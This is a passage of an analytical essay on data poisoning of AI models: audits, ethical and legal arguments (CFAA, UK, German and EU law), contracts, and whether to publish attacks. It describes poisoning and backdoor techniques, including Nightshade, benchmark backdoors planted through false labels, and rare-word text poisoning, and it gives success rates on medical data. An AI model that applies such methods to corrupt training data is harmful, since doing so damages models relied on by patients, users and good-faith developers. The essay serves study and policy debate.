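The owner of a private benchmark could let outside experts check a random sample of its items under a confidentiality agreement. The sample has to be random because a review of suspicious items, like OpenAI's, cannot give an error rate for the whole test.

Auditing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. Sander and colleagues point out that a developer could run the watermark test itself without handing over the model's parameters. The accuser would then have to trust that the developer had tested the right model. An independent auditor could run the test on the developer's computers and compare the tested model's hash with the hash of the version customers use.

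An accused developer should receive the key, the marked text, the threshold and the number of tests the accuser tried, including the failed ones. The developer could repeat the test on older models that cannot have seen the data. If those models score just as high, the test does not support the accusation. If they don't, the developer can still show from its training records that it had a licence, or that the text came from a supplier. Publishing the key would let others remove the mark from data already in circulation, so an owner might reveal it only to the auditor and the accused, or use a separate key for each release.

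A benchmark's maker who accuses a developer of training on the test faces the same questions. Testing the model on new, comparable items would provide more evidence. A model that memorised the test should score lower on the new items than on the originals, while one that learned the subject should score about the same. A lower score would still not show that the developer cheated, since a rival may have planted the test in the training data.

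## Legal and ethical arguments about who may poison data

An audit may show that an artist's altered pictures damaged a model, but not whether the artist had the right to alter them. Defenders of poisoning justify it in different ways, and their justifications imply different limits on whose data a poisoner may alter and whom the poisoner may harm.

### Defending one's own work

Nightshade's makers justify it by pointing to what Shan, speaking to Keegan, called "a huge power asymmetry between artists or individual creators and big companies". An artist can't stop a company from taking a picture but can make taking it costly, which Shan and colleagues call a "powerful disincentive". In Communications of the ACM, Zhao described the target as a company that scrapes images "despite opt-out lists and other measures".

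The alternatives to poisoning are weak. Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, points out that OpenAI's opt-out form promised to remove pictures only from "future" datasets. Yacura thinks Glaze and Nightshade "may provide some peace of mind" until stricter rules arrive. Bick (2024), writing for American lawyers, calls AI poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique", meaning a way to enforce a right without going to court.

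Others appeal to rights that everyone has. Thomson, an Australian media scholar, suggests seeing poisoning as a response to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) base their case on laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people object to some uses of their personal data. Their method adds rare words to a text dataset so that a language model trained on it does badly on ordinary text. But the right to object to a use of data does not obviously include a right to damage what others make with it.

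DailyAI reports that critics have compared Nightshade to a cyberattack, and Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* reports that they have compared it to "illegal" hacking. These comparisons are unfair to an artist who alters only her own pictures and does not break into anything. They fit better when someone poisons a collection that belongs to other people, which none of the arguments above would justify.

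### Poisoning as protest

A second group defends poisoning as political action. In 2021, MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* described a proposal by Northwestern University researchers for the public to use its data as leverage. People could withhold their data, as workers withhold labour in a strike, or contribute misleading data. The browser extension AdNauseam already does the latter by clicking on every advertisement, so that the clicks reveal nothing about the user.

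Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), by three researchers at Monash University, argues that poisoning "may constitute ethical civil disobedience" if AI companies infringe people's rights with the state's approval. The researchers compare it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. They also quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

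Rawls's account of civil disobedience sets a demanding standard for poisoners. *A Theory of Justice* describes it as a public act, done openly and with fair notice, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Parks's protest met that standard, but a perturbation meant to go unnoticed is not public. CoProtector's open warning comes closer. The salt is a more accurate comparison, though less favourable to poisoners, because the guests who tasted it had not underpaid anybody. The Monash researchers recognise this difficulty, writing that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

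*Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), on hidden changes to written text, makes a milder version of the argument. It recommends "a state of mind, not vigilantism" and adds, "If everyone wants your data, oblige them."

Wilkowski (*AI poisoning*, 2026) doubts that any of this amounts to resistance. Protecting individual pictures depends on each artist knowing about the tools and using them, and it leaves the AI systems that compete with artists as good as before. Wilkowski argues that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important purposes. But the more poisoning changes the whole industry, the less likely it is to affect only the companies that ignored an artist's refusal.

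The people behind Poison Fountain, which feeds faulty code to crawlers, don't want the poison confined. Futurism reports that they cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. If that is the reason for poisoning, it makes no sense to spare licensed training or to poison only one's own work, because a dangerous model trained with everyone's permission is still dangerous. The argument is consistent, but it requires more than AI being dangerous. Poison would also have to slow the most capable developers, who have the resources to test the code they collect, more than it hurt everyone else. A model with hidden faults is also not obviously safer than one without them.

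### Does the harm fall only on unauthorised trainers?

Small trainers depend most on public data, so they have the most reason to object to poisoning. Much of the cost of cleaning that data is the same whatever the trainer's budget. If a filter costs $500,000 to develop and test, that is 0.05% of a $1 billion budget but half of a $1 million one. Poison meant to correct an imbalance of power could therefore increase it, unless somebody publishes a filter that everyone can use.

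This objection is about who can bear the harm, and doesn't show that small trainers have permission. If an artist lets no one train on her work, universities don't have permission either. To test the claim that only unauthorised trainers suffer, we need cases where the trainer did nothing the owner could rightly forbid.

Poisoned files can reach developers through ordinary licensing. An illustrator may have given a picture agency the right to license her work to others. If the agency copies a treated picture from her website and sells it to a developer, the developer has paid for a poisoned file. Reposting is less clear. A fan might upload the same picture to a site that sells its users' uploads for training. The developer would have a contract that it reasonably believed was valid, but the fan had no permission to give. The poison would then harm a developer who acted in good faith but was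 not authorised to use the picture.

The law may also permit training that an owner opposes. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Commercial developers may also mine such works unless the owner has reserved the right. Lawyers disagree about how far these rules cover training image generators. In September 2024, a Hamburg court applied Germany's version of the research rule to LAION and rejected a photographer's claim over a picture that LAION had copied to compare it with its caption. The ruling covered compiling LAION's collection, not training on it. But if the picture had carried a Nightshade perturbation, the poison would have entered a collection that the court considered lawful to compile.

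In the United States, whether companies can lawfully train AI on scraped work depends largely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. An artist therefore can't know in advance which of the companies that scrape her website are acting lawfully.

How poisoning affects blind people depends on the method. They use software that reads out a picture's alt text, a description stored with the picture on a web page. The crude poisoning that Shan described to Keegan puts a false description there, which misleads blind visitors immediately, even if nobody trains on the page. Nightshade avoids this because its pictures match their descriptions, but its poisoned pictures could still reach developers of programs that describe pictures for blind people. The captioning program in the Nightshade experiments was not misled, but it had not trained on the poisoned pictures.

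In medicine, the people harmed would be patients who had no part in the dispute. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schöttner, 2026), a student presentation, cites research in which 200 to 400 poisoned images gave success rates of 65% to 85% in medical datasets of 100,000 to a million images. It also presents the other side, that patients may want to keep their records from large technology companies and that poisoning for privacy is often a response to earlier misuse. These are reasons to let patients withdraw their data, but they don't justify leaving altered scans in a dataset that doctors may rely on, since whoever receives a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to have misused the records.

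Users of ordinary image generators also bear some of the harm, whether or not they knew how the developer got its data. Shan's answer is that some collateral damage is worth accepting, which is therefore more defensible than claiming there is none. Shan compared the likely misuses to those of digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music that protect copyright but that companies have also abused.

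The amount of damage worth accepting depends on what an artist could have done to avoid it. Artists could prevent some of the accidents described here by giving licensees clean copies and labelling treated pictures, but neither step would help a research group that trains lawfully on an unlabelled copy.

### Pictures that only a chosen network can learn from

*Ungeneralizable Examples* (Ye and Wang, 2024) proposes a technical answer in which the owner perturbs pictures so that one chosen network learns from them almost normally while other networks learn badly. The owner must fix the chosen network's design and starting parameters in advance.

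A second network, the generator, produces the perturbations, and Ye and Wang train it with three aims. The first is to make the altered pictures push the chosen network's parameters in the same direction as the originals would. Let x be an original picture, x̃ its altered version, y its label and f_t the chosen network at stage t of its training. The generator minimises the average over pictures and stages of

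1 − cos( ∇ℓ(f_t(x), y), ∇ℓ(f_t(x̃), y) ),

where cos is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. If they agree throughout, the chosen network follows nearly the same path as it would on clean data.

The second aim is to mislead everyone else. The generator moves each picture's features away from the original's and towards the description of the least similar class, as measured by CLIP, a widely used network that compares pictures with text. The third aim is to stop outsiders from distilling the chosen network, which means training a new network to imitate its outputs.

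The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Altered pictures, with the chosen network as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen network | 95.1 | 93.9 | – |
| Same design, different starting parameters | 95.1 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Three other designs | 86.6 to 93.0 | 26.5 to 36.1 | 32.1 to 47.6 |

The method also worked on two harder datasets, where the chosen network lost about 3.5 points and the others lost 37 to 62. The third aim was important because, without it, outsiders who used the chosen network as a teacher reached 69.1% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10.

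The permission is narrow. The second row of the table shows that even a network of the same design fails if it starts from different random numbers, so the starting parameters work like a password. Ye and Wang assume that outsiders may have access to the chosen network and test whether they can copy its knowledge into a different one. But an outsider who had the chosen network's starting parameters could train it in the normal way. The owner would have to keep those parameters secret, and a licensee could still pass them on.

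Permission is also hard to extend to more networks. When two networks were chosen, both still scored above 93%, but two outside networks reached 43.3% and 49.3%. A licensee who wanted a newer design would need a new set of altered pictures. If a developer licensed work from a thousand artists who had each chosen a different network, no single network would satisfy them all. Ye and Wang tested only classifiers, so the method is not yet an alternative to Nightshade, which targets image generators.

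Under an ordinary licence, sending the customer the clean files is easier than using ungeneralizable examples. These examples would be more useful when an owner must publish a single version for everyone but knows exactly which network should learn from it. They don't help trainers whose permission comes from the law, because the owner can't list those trainers in advance and may not want them to succeed.

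### Computer-misuse law in the United States

Perturbing a picture you own and keep on your own computer is unlikely to break any law. Legal trouble could start when the picture damages somebody else's system.

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) applied the Act to an experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought such an attack "could plausibly" violate the Act, since prosecutors could argue that the poisoned examples were code that damaged the model. They were less sure about systems that learn from open-ended interaction, and asked when harmless inputs become malicious and when a model counts as damaged.

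Two years later, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) were more definite in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, where they considered poisoning a prima facie violation, meaning that it appears to meet the law's conditions unless the defendant can rebut this. The relevant provision covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. Victims can sue under the Act as well as report a crime.

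The legal scholars analysed the case of a person who sends inputs to a service that retrains on them. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release. An illustrator who posts a treated picture on her own website is in a different position, because she sends nothing to the developer until its crawler requests the file. A prosecutor could argue that her website still transmitted the picture and that she meant it to do damage. She could answer that the developer chose to fetch it and train on it. Someone who uploads poisoned data to a shared dataset is closer to the case the scholars analysed.

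Neither paper cites a court ruling on data poisoning. In 2018, the first noted that judges had "not had much cause" to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning. In April 2026, Stuff still described the legal status of poisoning by individuals as "less clear" than the duties of developers.

Another part of the CFAA forbids people to exceed their authorised access to a computer. Courts had disagreed over whether breaking a website's terms of use violated it. The Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, as the 2020 paper had predicted. According to the paper, poisoning would probably not violate this part under the narrower view, because the poisoner bypasses no technical barrier. The ruling did not change the provision on intentional damage.

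The protective tools differ most in the intent behind their use. A Glaze user can say that they only wanted to hide their style. A Nightshade user has a harder case, since the tool works by spoiling what a model learns, but could point to its makers' stated aim of encouraging licensing. Poison Fountain's organisers have announced that they want to inflict damage, which would make their intent easier to prove in a prosecution.

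Researchers have a little more protection. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a Justice Department policy of May 2022 that federal prosecutors should decline to bring cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The policy does not cover protest or self-defence, and it does not stop a company from suing. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) describes how 23 AI experts later called for stronger legal protection for people who test AI systems, partly because it was uncertain how the CFAA applied to systems such as ChatGPT.

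A developer might instead claim that the poisoner interfered with its property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that unwanted emails were not such an interference unless they damaged the recipient's computer system or impaired how it worked. Training on poisoned pictures makes the model worse but leaves the computers working as well as before. It is an open question whether harm to the model alone would be enough for such a claim.

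### The United Kingdom, Germany and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, with intent to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about such harm is also enough, so a poisoner could be at risk of prosecution without intending any damage. However, a prosecutor would have difficulty showing that posting one's own picture was an unauthorised act in relation to an AI developer's computer.

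Schöttner points to two sections of the German criminal code. Section 303a forbids unlawfully altering data, which seems unlikely to apply to an artist who alters her own. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, covers entering or transmitting data with intent to harm someone, if this seriously disrupts data processing important to that person. A saboteur who poisons a hospital's training data could well meet those conditions. For an artist, much would depend on whether she meant to harm the developer or only to keep her work out of the model.

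Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, notes that the Act does little to indicate which measures would be appropriate. The article puts a duty on the developer and does not settle whether the poisoner is liable. A developer of medical AI could therefore be at fault for failing to look for poisoned data, even if the person who planted it also broke the law.

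### Contracts

Contracts may decide more disputes than criminal law. An artist who posts pictures on her own website usually has no contract with the companies that scrape it. Someone who uploads files to a dataset host has accepted the host's terms, and if those forbid harmful or misleading uploads, uploading poisoned data would breach them even if it was not a crime. The host would then have a claim against the uploader, but a developer who later downloads the files may have no contract with the uploader.

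Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises UK companies that buy data to demand a warranty that the data is sound, the right to audit the supplier, prompt notice of incidents and a clear statement of who pays for any harm. With such a warranty, a developer who bought perturbed pictures would not have to prove that the photographer meant any harm. The photographer could be in breach simply because she had forgotten about the perturbation. The warranty would be hard on a careless photographer, but it would give her a reason to check her files before selling them.

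### Publishing tools and attacks

Shan and colleagues told four companies about Nightshade before releasing it as an app. Artists can use a protective tool only if it is public, but releasing it also spares a saboteur the work of writing one. Zhao estimated that a malicious user would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to the largest models, according to AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. That is not much of an obstacle, since one graphics card could make a thousand in about 26 hours at the 94 seconds per picture that the Nightshade team reported.

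Researchers who study attacks do not have to supply artists, so they can withhold more. *Distributed Denial of Science* protects its poisoned datasets with a password and makes them available only on request. During the experiment, the researchers also kept the data off the public internet so that no other scientist could come across it and believe it. They had to build a special program to show the data to the AI tools, which made the test less realistic.

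Holding back the poisoned files prevents that kind of accident, but it does much less to stop a deliberate attacker if the paper explains how the researchers made them. Wu and colleagues describe how they constructed BenchDoor's poisoned examples and what kinds of trigger they used, so a capable saboteur could probably make new ones without the originals. However, the technique of planting a backdoor through false labels had been public since 2017. Their paper added the idea of using a better benchmark score as bait, and benchmark users need to know about that at least as much as saboteurs do.

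Publishing a poisoning method gives saboteurs ideas and saves them time, but it doesn't give them access to a victim's data. It can also make attacks easier to catch, because a detector can learn from a public tool's output, as LightShed did with Nightshade. Saboteurs who can write a private variant gain most from a detailed paper, while less skilled ones gain most from a ready-made app. Researchers can therefore reduce the risk by describing an attack in full but withholding working code and poisoned files, as they can with programs that remove perturbations. Makers of protective tools can't withhold their code, but they could have their programs label every treated picture automatically.
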